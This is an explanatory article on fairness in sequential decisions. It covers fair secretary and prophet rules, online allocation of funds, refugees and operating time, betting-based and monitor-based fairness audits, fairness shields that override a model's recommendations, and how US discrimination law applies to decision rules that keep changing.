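In 2021, Correa and colleagues considered groups that an employer cannot compare directly, such as graduates of two school systems that grade differently. Under a cut-off rule adapted to this case, the employer rejects everyone until a fraction t of the season has passed, then hires the first candidate who is the best so far in their own group.

Suppose there are k large groups and arrivals are spread evenly over the season. If a group's best member arrives at time x after the cut-off, they get the job only if, in every group, the best candidate so far arrived before t. This has probability (t/x)^k. Averaged over all arrival times, each group's best member has a chance of

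(t − t^k)/(k − 1)

With two groups, the best cut-off is halfway through the season. Each group's best member then has a 25 per cent chance of being chosen, even if one group is ten times as large as the other. This makes the rule fairer between groups but less fair between early and late candidates, because the first half of the candidates now have no chance, instead of the first 37 per cent. With three groups, the first 58 per cent have no chance.

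Correa and colleagues also studied a version in which the employer knows how candidates' values are distributed and must hire a minimum expected number from each group. According to *Individual Fairness in Prophet Inequalities* (Arsenis and Kleinberg, 2022), an online rule can always get at least half the value that a rule with full foresight would get under the same minimums, and no higher fraction can be guaranteed.

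Employers may also have predicted scores before the interviews. Relying on these scores helps if they are accurate, but an excellent candidate whose score is too low may have no chance of being hired. *Fair Secretaries with Unfair Predictions* (2024) therefore proposes a method that guarantees each of the k best candidates a minimum chance of acceptance, even when the predictions are wrong. The guarantee does not cover other candidates.

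With several places to fill, an employer or a town may also want the people selected to represent those affected by the choice. *Fairness in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin, 2025) applies proportionality rules from elections, which are meant to be fair to voters rather than to candidates. For example, if 40 of 100 voters agree on enough candidates, about two of the five places on a committee should go to candidates they support. When candidates arrive one at a time, the committee may be full before those candidates appear. Papasotiropoulos and Pishbin found that a leading definition of proportionality has limitations in this setting, and they adapted voting rules such as the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter an equal budget to spend on candidates.

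### When the employer knows what to expect

The employer can do better if it knows how each candidate's value is distributed, perhaps from their CV, and learns the exact value at the interview. A *prophet inequality* compares the employer's results with those of a prophet who sees every value in advance. In 1977 Krengel and Sucheston showed that the employer can always achieve an expected value at least half the prophet's. One way is to hire the first candidate worth at least half the expected value of the best.

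No rule can guarantee more than half of the prophet's expected value. Suppose the first candidate is worth 1, and the second is worth 100 with probability 1 per cent and 0 otherwise. Hiring either one gives the employer an expected value of 1, while the prophet's expected value is 1.99.

Arsenis and Kleinberg define two ways to be fair to individuals in this model. *Identity-independent fairness* requires that a candidate's chance of being selected depend only on their value, so two equally good candidates have the same chance. *Time-independent fairness* requires that a given person with a given value have the same chance whenever they arrive.

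Their example of the first is a ride service with one driver. One customer requests a ride every day and another every ninth day. If the service tosses a coin when both want a ride, it refuses half of the occasional customer's requests but only 5.6 per cent of the regular customer's. If it instead gives the occasional customer the ride with probability 9/10, it refuses 10 per cent of each customer's requests.

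To see how a rule can satisfy both conditions, suppose two candidates are each worth either 1 or nothing. Candidate 1 turns out to be good with probability 1/2 and candidate 2 with probability 2/3. An employer that hires the first good candidate it meets always hires candidate 1 if they are good and come first, but only a third of the time if they are good and come second. Arsenis and Kleinberg's method works as follows:

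1. Before the interviews, solve a linear program for the chance p that a candidate with each value should have.
2. At each interview, calculate Q, the probability that the job is still open at that point.
3. If it is open, hire the candidate with probability p/Q.

Here p for a good candidate can be at most 0.6. If candidate 1 comes first, the employer hires them with probability 0.6 if they are good. The job is then still open with probability 0.7, so the employer hires a good candidate 2 with probability 0.6/0.7, or about 86 per cent. Each good candidate has a 60 per cent chance of being hired in either order. The employer's expected value falls from 0.83 to 0.70 because it sometimes turns a good candidate away and ends up with nobody.

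Arsenis and Kleinberg proved that a rule with both kinds of fairness can get half the prophet's value. They start from an idealised plan that achieves at least the prophet's value, gives candidates of equal value the same chance of being hired, and makes at most one hire on average. They then halve each candidate's chance. With the halved chances, the job is open with probability at least one half when any candidate arrives, so the employer can always give that candidate the halved chance.

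If the employer has to hire somebody, the guarantee no longer holds. The last candidate must then get the job if it is still open, regardless of their value. Under time-independent fairness, any candidate might come last, so no candidate's chance can depend on their value. With many candidates who each have a small chance of being exceptional, the employer does little better than picking one at random.

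The rule also uses the distributions of the candidates' values, but the employer does not need to know them exactly. With two independent samples from each candidate's distribution, the employer can satisfy both conditions and still get some fixed share of the prophet's value.

### Two places and six arrivals

Suppose a training programme has two places and six applicants, four from group A and two from group B. It might use one of three rules:

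- **Threshold.** It accepts the first two applicants who score at least 70.
- **Lottery.** It accepts each arrival with probability equal to the number of places left divided by the number of applicants left, counting the current one. Everyone then has a chance of exactly one third.
- **Reserved place.** It keeps the threshold of 70 but holds one of the places for group B.

| Arrival | Group | Score | Threshold | Lottery | Reserved place |
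|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 72 | accept | 1/3 | accept |
| 2 | A | 65 | reject | 1/3 | reject |
| 3 | A | 80 | accept | 1/3 | no place left for A |
| 4 | B | 68 | no place left | 1/3 | reject |
| 5 | B | 90 | no place left | 1/3 | accept |
| 6 | A | 75 | no place left | 1/3 | no place left |
| Total score | | | 152 | 150 on average | 162 |

The threshold rule misses the strongest applicant because two weaker ones came first. In this order, it does barely better than the lottery, which ignores scores. Over all possible orders, the threshold rule averages 158.5, the lottery 150, and the reserved place about 165.7.

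The reserved place does so well because the best applicant happens to be from group B. If applicants 1 and 5 swapped scores, the reserved place's average would fall to about 153.7, while the threshold would still average 158.5. If nobody from group B scored 70, the programme would have to leave the place empty or give it to someone else before the last suitable applicant had gone. This comparison does not address whether the law allows a reserved place.

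If the programme knew in advance that four applicants would score at least 70, it could remove the effect of arrival order. It could accept each of them with probability equal to the number of places left divided by the number of qualified applicants it had not yet decided on. Each would have a 50 per cent chance in any order, and the average score would remain 158.5. In practice, a programme has to estimate how many qualified applicants will come. If it expects too many, it will finish with empty places, and if it expects too few, it will again fill up before the last ones arrive.

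### Dividing a supply among everyone who arrives

Some resources can be split. A relief fund can give every town something, but it has to settle each town's share before it sees the needs of the next. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, let town i receive a share aᵢ of the fund and a benefit uᵢ = aᵢXᵢ, where the fund learns Xᵢ, the benefit per unit, only when the town's turn comes. It aims to maximise

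W = ((1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0 this is the ordinary average. As α approaches 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which Nash regret also uses, and for very large α only the worst-off town counts.

The results depend on whether the fund must be fair in expectation or in what actually happens. Barman and colleagues and Ghosh make this choice differently for Nash regret. Dütting and colleagues proved that a fund that must be fair in expectation and knows the distributions can get half the prophet's result for every α, as in the classic problem.

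For fairness in actual outcomes, the guarantee is at least 19 per cent when α is between 0 and 1. When α is greater than 1, it is only 1/n, which an equal split already achieves. When α is large, a town where each unit does little good needs a large share to keep up. Whoever divides the fund has to choose that share before knowing whether a town with an even greater need will follow, while the prophet can save exactly enough for both. At α = 1, the measure is the geometric mean, which depends on the product of the shares multiplied by the product of the Xᵢ, so equal shares are best whatever the Xᵢ turn out to be.

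If the fund has only past samples from each distribution and α is greater than 1, no finite number of samples improves on a guarantee of 1/n, even for fairness in expectation. For α up to 1, on the order of n log n samples per town are enough for a guarantee that does not shrink as n grows. But the constant in the theorem is only about 0.18 per cent, so an equal split has the better guarantee when there are fewer than about 550 towns.

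### Steering by running prices

An organisation that makes thousands of decisions can correct its course as it goes. Chen, Günlük and colleagues, in *Online Decision Making with Fairness over Time*, give a method for any long-run target that forms a convex set, such as "the busiest and least busy workers' average workloads differ by at most ρ". The method attaches a price to each quantity in the target:

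1. Start with all prices at zero.
2. When a case arrives, choose the option with the highest reward after subtracting the price of its effect on each quantity.
3. Among all the outcomes that the target allows, find the one with the highest value at current prices.
4. Compare the actual decision with that outcome. Raise the price of any quantity where the decision went over it, and lower the price where it fell short.
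5. Make these adjustments smaller as the run goes on.

Step 4 may also need a correction to remove price changes that do not affect the target. For workload gaps, for example, only the differences between workers' prices matter.

Suppose an agency wants to divide cases equally between two caseworkers. Every case is worth 0.7 if A handles it and 0.6 if B does. In this simplified example, each case sent to A raises A's price by 0.02 and lowers B's by 0.02, and each case sent to B does the reverse. The first three cases go to A, which brings A's price to 0.06 and B's to −0.06. After subtracting these prices, a case is worth 0.64 with A and 0.66 with B, so the fourth goes to B. The cases then alternate, and A stays two or three cases ahead.

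For m quantities and T rounds, Chen and colleagues prove that the total deviation from the target is at most of order √(mT), regardless of the sequence in which cases arrive. With two caseworkers and 10,000 cases, the bound is about 141 times a constant. The reward also stays within about √(mT) of the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, but only if the cases arrive in random order.

These guarantees require that some mixture of the available options meets the target with room to spare in every round. If the target is only a capacity limit, an algorithm can stay within it by refusing everyone once supplies run low. That does not work for a target about relative workloads, because refusing new cases doesn't undo an existing gap, and the agency may not be free to refuse anybody. The method therefore allows small violations.

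As with quotas for brokers, some clients are worse off. The fourth client in the example gets a less effective caseworker than the third only because the price has changed.

### Placing refugees

The same problem arises when an agency assigns refugees to cities with limited housing. *Fair Online Resource Allocation* (En, Faenza and colleagues, 2026) describes 50 batches of 100 refugees and two cities with 2,500 places each. Suppose half the refugees have a 70 per cent chance of finding work in city 1 and a 30 per cent chance in city 2. For the other half, the chances are 68 and 32 per cent. To maximise employment, the agency sends the first group to city 1 and the second to city 2. The two groups are nearly identical, but the first now has a 70 per cent chance of finding work and the second has a 32 per cent chance.

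En and colleagues apply the Lipschitz condition within each batch, so the expected outcomes of two people in the same batch may differ by at most d/γ, where d is the distance between them. A larger γ makes the rule stricter. With γ = 1 and a distance of 0.02, the agency can give the first type a 52.5 per cent chance of city 1 and the second type a 47.5 per cent chance, which makes their employment chances 51.0 and 49.1 per cent. The expected number of jobs falls from 2,550 to about 2,503, a loss of 2 per cent.

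En and colleagues prove that, for γ of at least 1/2, the best fair plan keeps at least a share of order 1/γ of the value of the best unconstrained plan. The proof constructs a plan that is fair at γ = 1/2, then meets stricter levels by multiplying everyone's chances of any placement by the same factor. At γ = 4 that factor is one eighth, which narrows the gaps between people's chances but leaves at least seven eighths of the places empty. The fairness condition would allow a programme to run this way, though nobody proposes it.

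Their online algorithm sets a penalty for using a place in each city. For each batch, it finds the fair set of lotteries with the highest expected employment after subtracting these penalties, draws the placements, and raises the penalty for any city that is filling too fast. If a draw needs more places than remain, the basic version leaves the whole batch unplaced, though En and colleagues note that a real programme could be more lenient. With a fixed batch size, regret against the best fair plan is of order √T over T batches.

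The test used survey data from 3,674 refugee families at six sites in Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia. The table shows total expected employment, based on a model's estimates of each family's employment chances at every site.

| | No fairness rule | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All arrivals known in advance | 2,679 | 2,673 | 2,647 | 2,450 | 1,974 |
| Batches arrive one at a time | 2,584 | 2,396 | 2,376 | 2,234 | 1,946 |

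En and colleagues emphasise that a fair plan at γ = 1 keeps more than 98 per cent of the unconstrained value, but that figure assumes the agency knows all arrivals in advance. When batches arrive one at a time, fairness at γ = 1 reduces the value by 8 per cent, and even the mildest setting reduces it by 7 per cent. This loss is still modest compared with the harm the rule prevents. The unconstrained algorithm broke the condition for γ = 1 in about a quarter of the pairs they compared, and it left a substantial number of families with almost no chance of work.

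The employment estimates are the weakest part of the test, because the data show how each family fared only at the site where it lived. The rule also compares families only within a batch, so two identical families that arrive a week apart may face different prices and get different chances.

### Keeping the same chances over time

Chen, Li and Ye (2021), in *Fairer LP-based Online Allocation via Analytical Center*, illustrate this problem with a hospital that has too few operating hours for two types of patient, one needing short operations and one needing long ones. The hospital could keep its operating rooms equally busy by taking only the first type until the middle of the period and only the second type after that. Both types would get the same number of hours, but everyone who came in the wrong half for their type would be turned away. It would be fairer to accept each type with a constant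 probability throughout the period.

When several plans are equally good for the hospital, Chen, Li and Ye use the *analytic centre*, a kind of average that lies well inside the set of best plans. Suppose there are three types of request and two limited resources. One best plan accepts two thirds of types 1 and 2 and none of type 3. Another accepts half of type 3 and none of the others. The analytic centre accepts 22 per cent of type 3 and 37 per cent of types 1 and 2, for the same total reward.

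The hospital doesn't know at first how common each type is, so it repeats the following steps for each arrival:

1. Estimate how common each type is from the arrivals so far.
2. Find the analytic centre of the best plans, given the average amount of each resource left per remaining round.
3. For any resource that this plan would not use up, go back to the average available at the start, so that a growing surplus doesn't make the hospital more generous to later patients.
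4. Solve the problem again and accept the new arrival with the resulting probability for their type.

*Cumulative unfairness* is the total squared distance between the acceptance probabilities the hospital uses and those of the ideal plan. Chen, Li and Ye prove that, under conditions on the resources that run out, it grows only as log T while regret stays below a constant. The fairness bound also contains the ninth power of the number of types, which is 19,683 for three types, so it guarantees nothing at 10,000 rounds. Chen, Li and Ye expect a better proof could reduce this factor.

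Fairness reduces the total reward so little here because the method only chooses among plans that are already optimal. In the example with three types, accepting a request of type 3 earns 2 units. If it earned 2.1, the only optimal plan, and therefore the analytic centre, would be to accept half of the type 3 requests and no others. The hospital would then refuse every request of types 1 and 2, and a policy that did so from the first day would have a cumulative unfairness of zero.

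## Testing for unfairness while decisions are still being made

The methods described so far build a fairness condition into the decision rule. An auditor usually has to judge somebody else's rule by watching its decisions as they come in. Finding unfairness early spares later applicants from it, so the auditor has good reason to check often, but ordinary statistical tests don't account for repeated checking.

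### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose an auditor compares a lender's approval rates in groups A and B with a significance test at the 5 per cent level. If the lender treats the groups alike, one test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. If the auditor runs a new test on each month's applicants, the chance of at least one false alarm in k months is 1 − 0.95^k. That is 40 per cent after ten months and 95 per cent after five years.

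Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, measured this with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the one observed. They set the tests to false alarm rates between 1 and 10 per cent and ran one on each new batch of data. In the few cases where repeated testing detected real unfairness sooner than their own method, it also raised false alarms in at least about half of all runs.

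The auditor can correct for repetition by making each test stricter than the one before. If the first batch gets half of the 5 per cent, the second a quarter and so on, the total chance of a false alarm stays below 5 per cent. But the tenth batch is tested at the 0.005 per cent level, so the auditor becomes very slow to notice unfairness. The correction also relies on the rule and the applicants staying the same. When Chugg and colleagues replaced the model partway through a run, even the corrected tests sometimes had false alarm rates above 10 per cent, the highest level the researchers had set.

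### Betting against equal treatment

Their alternative is a game. The auditor starts with one unit of play money and in each round sees one decision from each group, with Y = 1 for an approval and Y = 0 for a refusal. The auditor's wealth W changes as follows:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ · (1 + λₜ(Y_A − Y_B))

The bet λₜ lies between −1 and 1, and the auditor must choose it before seeing the round's decisions. A positive bet wins when the lender approves the applicant from A and declines the one from B. If both groups have the same chance of approval, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so no betting strategy can expect a profit. *Ville's inequality*, from 1939, then limits the chance of ever getting rich:

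P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

For α = 0.05, the auditor raises the alarm at 20 units. Because the inequality holds for all rounds simultaneously, the auditor can check the total after every decision and stop at any time while keeping the false alarm rate at or below 5 per cent. The table shows eight rounds with a fixed bet of 0.5.

| Round | Applicant from A | Applicant from B | Multiplier | Wealth |
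|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve | decline | 1.5 | 1.50 |
| 2 | approve | approve | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | approve | decline | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 4 | decline | approve | 0.5 | 1.13 |
| 5 | approve | decline | 1.5 | 1.69 |
| 6 | approve | decline | 1.5 | 2.53 |
| 7 | decline | decline | 1 | 2.53 |
| 8 | approve | decline | 1.5 | 3.80 |

The lender has approved six of eight applicants from A and two of eight from B, but the auditor's wealth is still far below 20. Four more rounds like the last would bring it to 19.2, and a fifth would bring it to 28.8, at which point the auditor would raise the alarm.

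An auditor who bets too much can lose money against an unfair lender. If the lender approves 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B, a constant bet of 0.5 shrinks the auditor's wealth in the long run. The best constant bet is 0.2, which reaches 20 units after about 300 pairs of applicants. With approval rates of 70 and 50 per cent the best bet is 0.4, and about 73 pairs are enough. The auditor doesn't know these rates, so Chugg and colleagues use a method called Online Newton Step, which starts with a bet of zero, adjusts it after every round and never goes beyond ½ in either direction. For a gap of Δ, they prove that the expected time to an alarm is at most of order

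(1/Δ²) · log(1/(Δ²α))

The test remains valid even if the lender retrains its model every night, because the multiplier averages 1 in any round in which the two groups have equal chances, whatever rule the lender uses that day. But changes in the rule can delay the alarm or prevent it. If the lender is fair for 10,000 rounds and then becomes unfair, the proof allows up to another 10,000 rounds before the alarm, because the auditor's money can run down during the fair rounds. If the groups' chances differ for a while and then become equal again, the alarm may never sound.

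If the rules permit a gap of up to ε, the auditor plays two games, one betting that A is ahead by more than ε and the other that B is. The auditor raises an alarm when the money in either game has grown 40-fold. The time to an alarm now depends on Δ − ε, so with a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 10 points takes roughly four times as long to detect as it would with no tolerance.

An auditor whose budget runs out before the alarm is raised can run one final test. They draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and declare the lender unfair if their wealth is at least U/α. If α is 0.05, an auditor with 12 units does so with probability 60 per cent. The false alarm rate stays within α, but a lender might reasonably object to a verdict that depends on a random number.

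The test takes longer when one group is small, because the auditor can bet only when both groups have new arrivals. If one applicant in 50 is from group B, the auditor places about one bet per 50 applicants, comparing the applicant from B with the average of recent applicants from A. With approval rates of 70 and 50 per cent, the test would raise an alarm after a roughly estimated 2,200 applicants, compared with about 150 if the groups were equally common.

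### How long real audits take

Chugg and colleagues tried the method in 2023 on models trained on credit, census and health insurance data. In the credit data, among people with the same outcome, the model's average prediction differed by 3.4 percentage points between those with and without university-level education. Betting almost always detected unfairness sooner than permutation tests with the same false alarm rate. A permutation test first run after 1,500 results would have detected the credit gap on that run. For a gap of this size at α = 0.05, the explicit bound in the proof is about a million pairs, so it isn't useful for planning an audit.

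*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) reports more recent figures. Its auditor sends up to 4,000 records to a model and tracks how much better the results fit a gap above 5 points than one below it. Unlike the betting test, this audit can also clear a model. The table shows results for two models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The audits compare men and women, and each was run 20 times.

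| Data | What the auditor compares | True gap | Average queries | Runs with the right verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | All positive predictions | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% |
| Californian census | All positive predictions | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% |
| Californian census | Positive predictions among high earners | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 70% |
| Adult | Positive predictions among high earners | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% |

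In these four audits, every run either reached the right verdict or was inconclusive. A test that always used all the available queries was right in at least 95 per cent of runs. Stopping early therefore saves queries but makes the audit less reliable when the gap is close to the limit. Comparing high earners is harder partly because there are fewer of them to query. The size of the gap also depends on the measure used. A version of the Adult model trained to equalize positive predictions had a gap of only 0.4 points on that measure, but 32 points among high earners.

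When the auditor could see the model's internal scores before they were converted into probabilities, the second audit needed an average of 708 queries instead of 2,349. But the auditor then tests for a gap in average scores, which can exist even when decisions don't differ between the two groups. The stopping thresholds also lack the guarantee that Ville's inequality provides. In another audit, 2 of the 20 runs ended in a false alarm even though the model was well within the limit.

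Betting can also be extended to clear a system. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) adds a second bet, against the auditor's claim that they will find a failure. Its error guarantee holds no matter how the auditor picks the test cases. The experiment tested whether a language model that extracts social information from clinical notes was robust, not whether it was fair between groups.

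### Monitors that track the gap

An auditor can't learn the size of the gap from an alarm alone. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that estimate the gap as an interval and update it after each decision, in under a millisecond. A monitor is *pointwise sound* if its interval contains the true gap with probability 1 − δ at any single time, and *uniformly sound* if, with probability 1 − δ, its intervals contain the true gap at all times at once.

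The weaker promise fails for anyone who keeps watching. Henzinger and colleagues prove that if a standard 95 per cent interval follows the results of a fair coin forever, it is certain to exclude the truth at some point. A simple remedy is to widen the interval so that the chances of error at all the different times add up to no more than δ. For an approval rate based on n applicants, the radius changes from √(ln(2/δ)/2n) to

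√(ln(π²n²/3δ)/2n)

Suppose the lender has approved 1,200 of 2,000 applicants from group A and 90 of 200 from group B, a gap of 15 points. If each group's interval gets half of a 5 per cent error allowance, the pointwise interval for the gap runs from 1 to 29 points, which appears to prove unfairness because it excludes zero. The uniform interval runs from −12 to 42 points, which includes zero, so the lender could still be treating the groups equally. Nearly three quarters of the uniform interval's width comes from group B. Henzinger and colleagues also use methods that give tighter intervals, but no method can make up for having only 200 applicants from that group.

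Their monitors measure fairness in the run that actually happens. If a lender tosses a coin on its first day to decide which group to favour permanently, it is fair in expectation before the toss but unfair in every possible run, and a monitor that follows the actual frequencies will detect the unfairness. The guarantees assume that the decision rule never changes, so they don't cover a lender that learns. The same researchers' 2023 monitors allow applicants to change in response to decisions, but their guarantee is only pointwise.

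In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that plots group rates over time and warns when the gap passes a set limit. They applied it to the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions from December 2025, which Google had to report to a public EU database. The share of decisions made automatically stayed above 90 per cent for Italian and English content, but often fell below 80 per cent for German. On weekends, German moderation was almost fully automated, which suggests that staffing played a part.

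These figures describe how Google made the decisions, but not whether the decisions were right. The tool also compares raw frequencies, so a small group can trigger a warning by chance. To prevent this, users can pull early estimates towards a starting value. For example, with a starting value of 50 per cent and a weight of 20 applicants, two approvals out of two count as 55 per cent instead of 100.

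### Outcomes that the auditor never sees

An auditor can compare approval rates using decisions alone. Comparing error rates requires outcomes, and under one-sided feedback a lender has none for the people it declined. Chugg and colleagues' method can correct for an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of applicants who are underrepresented in it. This works only if every kind of applicant has some chance of entering the sample, so a lender would have to approve at random a few people it would normally decline.

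Large weights also slow the test, because the auditor must make smaller bets to avoid going into debt. If some kind of applicant appears in the sample at a tenth of its true share, the bound on the time to an alarm grows about 400-fold, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Even when outcomes are observed, they can come too late to help. Baumeister and colleagues also ran their tool on COMPAS, where the outcome is whether a defendant reoffends within two years, so a warning about error rates concerns decisions made two years earlier.

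### Shields that change decisions

Monitors leave it to somebody else to act. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, place a second program between the model and the applicant. For each person, this *fairness shield* sees their group, the model's recommendation rₜ and the cost cₜ of overruling it, and then makes the final decision yₜ. By a deadline T, the approval rates of the two groups may differ by at most κ. The shield solves

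minimise E[Σₜ cₜ · 1(yₜ ≠ rₜ)]

subject to |a_A/n_A − a_B/n_B| ≤ κ after round T, in every possible run

where n_A and a_A count the applicants and approvals in group A, and likewise for B. Cano and colleagues compute the solution backwards from the deadline:

1. Assign a future cost of zero to every final tally that meets the target and an infinite cost to every other.
2. Go back one round. For each tally and each kind of applicant who might come next, compare keeping the recommendation with overruling it, including the future cost that each choice leads to. Pick the cheaper one.
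3. Average these costs over the applicants who might come, which gives the future cost of the tally. Repeat from step 2 until the first round.

A shield for 100 applicants takes about a second to compute because it tracks only the four counts, not the order of past decisions. Computing it also requires an estimate of who will apply. If that estimate is wrong, the shield still meets the target but overrules the model more than necessary.

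This guarantee can determine the last applicant's outcome regardless of what is in their file. Suppose the groups' approval rates may differ by at most 10 percentage points after 100 applicants. After 99, the lender has approved 30 of 50 from group A and 24 of 49 from group B. If the last applicant is from B, the shield must approve them, because a refusal would leave the rates at 60 and 48 per cent. If they are from A, it must decline them, because an approval would make the rates 61 and 49 per cent.

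The shield could have prevented the problem one round earlier by approving applicant 99, who was from group B and whom the model recommended refusing. Either decision on applicant 100 would then have met the target. But the shield waits, because approving applicant 99 would certainly mean overruling the model, while the model may recommend the required decision for applicant 100 anyway. If both groups and both recommendations are equally likely, waiting leaves a 50% chance of having to overrule the model.

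Cano and colleagues tested shields on four public data sets, with 100 applicants per run for approval rates and 75 for equal opportunity. Without a shield, the models missed the target in 44 per cent of cases for approval rates and 65 per cent for equal opportunity. With a shield, they always met it at the deadline. Some of the misses would have been due to chance. If a lender gives everyone a 50 per cent chance of approval and 50 people apply from each group, the approval rates differ by more than 10 points in about 27 per cent of runs. A betting test would rarely flag this lender as unfair, but a shield would still override its decisions.

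With a target of 10 points for approval rates, the shield's effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.2 percentage points to a loss of 8.7. With the same target for equal opportunity, accuracy fell by 1.6 to 60.5 points, and the losses were worst on German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records. A loss of 60 points would leave even a perfect classifier right only 40 per cent of the time. The experiments penalised every change equally, so nothing steered the shield towards overruling borderline recommendations before clear ones. The equal opportunity version also needs each person's true outcome after the decision, even if the person was declined.

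The largest losses for approval rates were on Bank Marketing, where the smaller age group makes up 2.6 per cent of the records. About 19 per cent of random runs of 100 would include exactly one member of that group. In those runs, the group's approval rate is either 0 or 100 per cent, so the shield has to approve at most 10 per cent or at least 90 per cent of everyone else.

Many organisations face a new deadline every quarter. If they use the same shield each time, they can meet the target every quarter but miss it over the year if the mix of applicants changes. Demographic parity in every round has the same problem. In an extreme case, two quarters with no gap combine into a gap of nearly 100 percentage points.

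Cano and colleagues' *dynamic shield* therefore recomputes its plan at the start of each period from the full tally of decisions so far, so new applicants may gain or lose because of an imbalance that arose before they applied. Over ten periods of 50 applicants, it met the target in every run. With a target of 10 points, it reduced accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 points when the target applied to approval rates and by 2.3 to 14.3 points when it applied to equal opportunity. The condition its guarantee depends on held in only half of the equal opportunity cases. The shield stops intervening when that condition fails, which explains part of the smaller loss of accuracy.

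## What discrimination law and AI regulation ask of rules that keep changing

Just before its deadline, a fairness shield may have to reject an applicant from group A when it would have approved someone from group B with the same file. If the groups are races or sexes and the decision is about a job, this is *disparate treatment* under US law, and the shield's log of overruled recommendations would be good evidence for the applicant. Monitoring the gap between the groups avoids this problem, but acting on the results may raise it again.

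### Proving unequal treatment with a comparator

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to treat anyone worse because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers rarely admit to doing so, so a rejected applicant usually has to rely on circumstantial evidence. Under *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973), the applicant can start by showing that they were qualified and that the employer rejected them but kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer must then give a lawful reason for the rejection, and the applicant can try to show that it is a pretext. The Supreme Court thought the employer's treatment of *comparators*, people of another race in a comparable situation, was especially relevant.

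Federal courts differ on how similar a comparator must be to the plaintiff. The Eleventh Circuit has required similarity "in all material respects" since 2019, and courts often ask whether the same person made both decisions under the same policy. Suppose an employer's model rejects a woman in June, although a man with a nearly identical file got an interview in March. If the employer retrained the model in April, the employer can argue that the two applicants faced different rules, but it needs to have kept both versions to support that argument. If the June version also rejects the man's file, the update probably explains the difference, but if that version accepts his file, the woman has a much stronger case.

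Heidari and Krause designed their consistency window with this kind of claim in mind, but the legal test is different. Two men of the same race with identical files who get different answers in March and June usually have no claim, because neither can say that the employer treated him worse for a protected reason. An earlier applicant can still serve as a comparator after 50 arrivals, although a long interval makes it easier for the employer to explain the difference. An employer that explores by lottery can give the draw as its reason, provided the odds did not depend on a protected trait and the employer recorded them.

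### The four-fifths rule on a moving stream

An employer can also break Title VII without intending to. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma or a test score that had little to do with the work and excluded Black applicants more often. This is *disparate impact*, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the steps of a claim:

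1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

A learning algorithm may supply the evidence for step 3. A method like Hedge keeps a running score for every candidate rule, so the employer's own records may show that another cut-off was just as accurate and rejected fewer people from one group.

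For step 1, the usual rough measure is the *four-fifths rule* from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it is based on small numbers.

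The table describes an employer that updates its screening model every week. Each month, 100 people from group A and 50 from group B apply.

| Period | Selected from A | Selected from B | Lower rate divided by higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 of 100 | 12 of 50 | 0.60 |
| February | 40 of 100 | 12 of 50 | 0.60 |
| March | 40 of 100 | 15 of 50 | 0.75 |
| April | 40 of 100 | 18 of 50 | 0.90 |
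| May | 40 of 100 | 21 of 50 | 0.95 |
| June | 40 of 100 | 24 of 50 | 0.83 |
| January to March | 120 of 300 | 39 of 150 | 0.65 |
| April to June | 120 of 300 | 63 of 150 | 0.95 |
| January to June | 240 of 600 | 102 of 300 | 0.85 |

The employer fails the test in the first quarter but passes it in the second and over the half-year as a whole. A rolling three-month window gives 0.65 at the end of March, 0.75 at the end of April and 0.90 at the end of May. The April figure still fails, although that month's decisions pass on their own.

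The Guidelines suggest looking at a longer period when the numbers are too small to be reliable. January's gap of 16 percentage points is 1.94 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96, while the first quarter's gap is 2.9 standard errors. But when a rule changes weekly, a longer period also includes decisions made by other versions of the rule, and by June these hide the problem that the first-quarter data would have confirmed.

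The choice of period depends partly on what counts as the "particular employment practice". If each weekly version is a separate practice, few applicants will have enough data to challenge one. However, the statute lets a court treat a decision process as a single practice if the applicant shows that its elements cannot be separated for analysis. In May 2025, a federal court in California allowed applicants aged 40 and over to pursue age discrimination claims together in *Mobley v. Workday*, treating the software company's recommendation system as a common policy even though many employers used it.

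A good half-year total may not protect the employer either. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of Black candidates and 80 per cent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones, but the Supreme Court held that people who had failed the test could still sue, because Title VII protects individuals. The case concerned stages of one selection process, so a court would have to extend it to successive months. The reasoning fits, though, since a person rejected in January gains nothing from a higher promotion rate in June.

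### Enforcement since April 2025

On 23 April 2025, President Trump directed federal agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions based on race.

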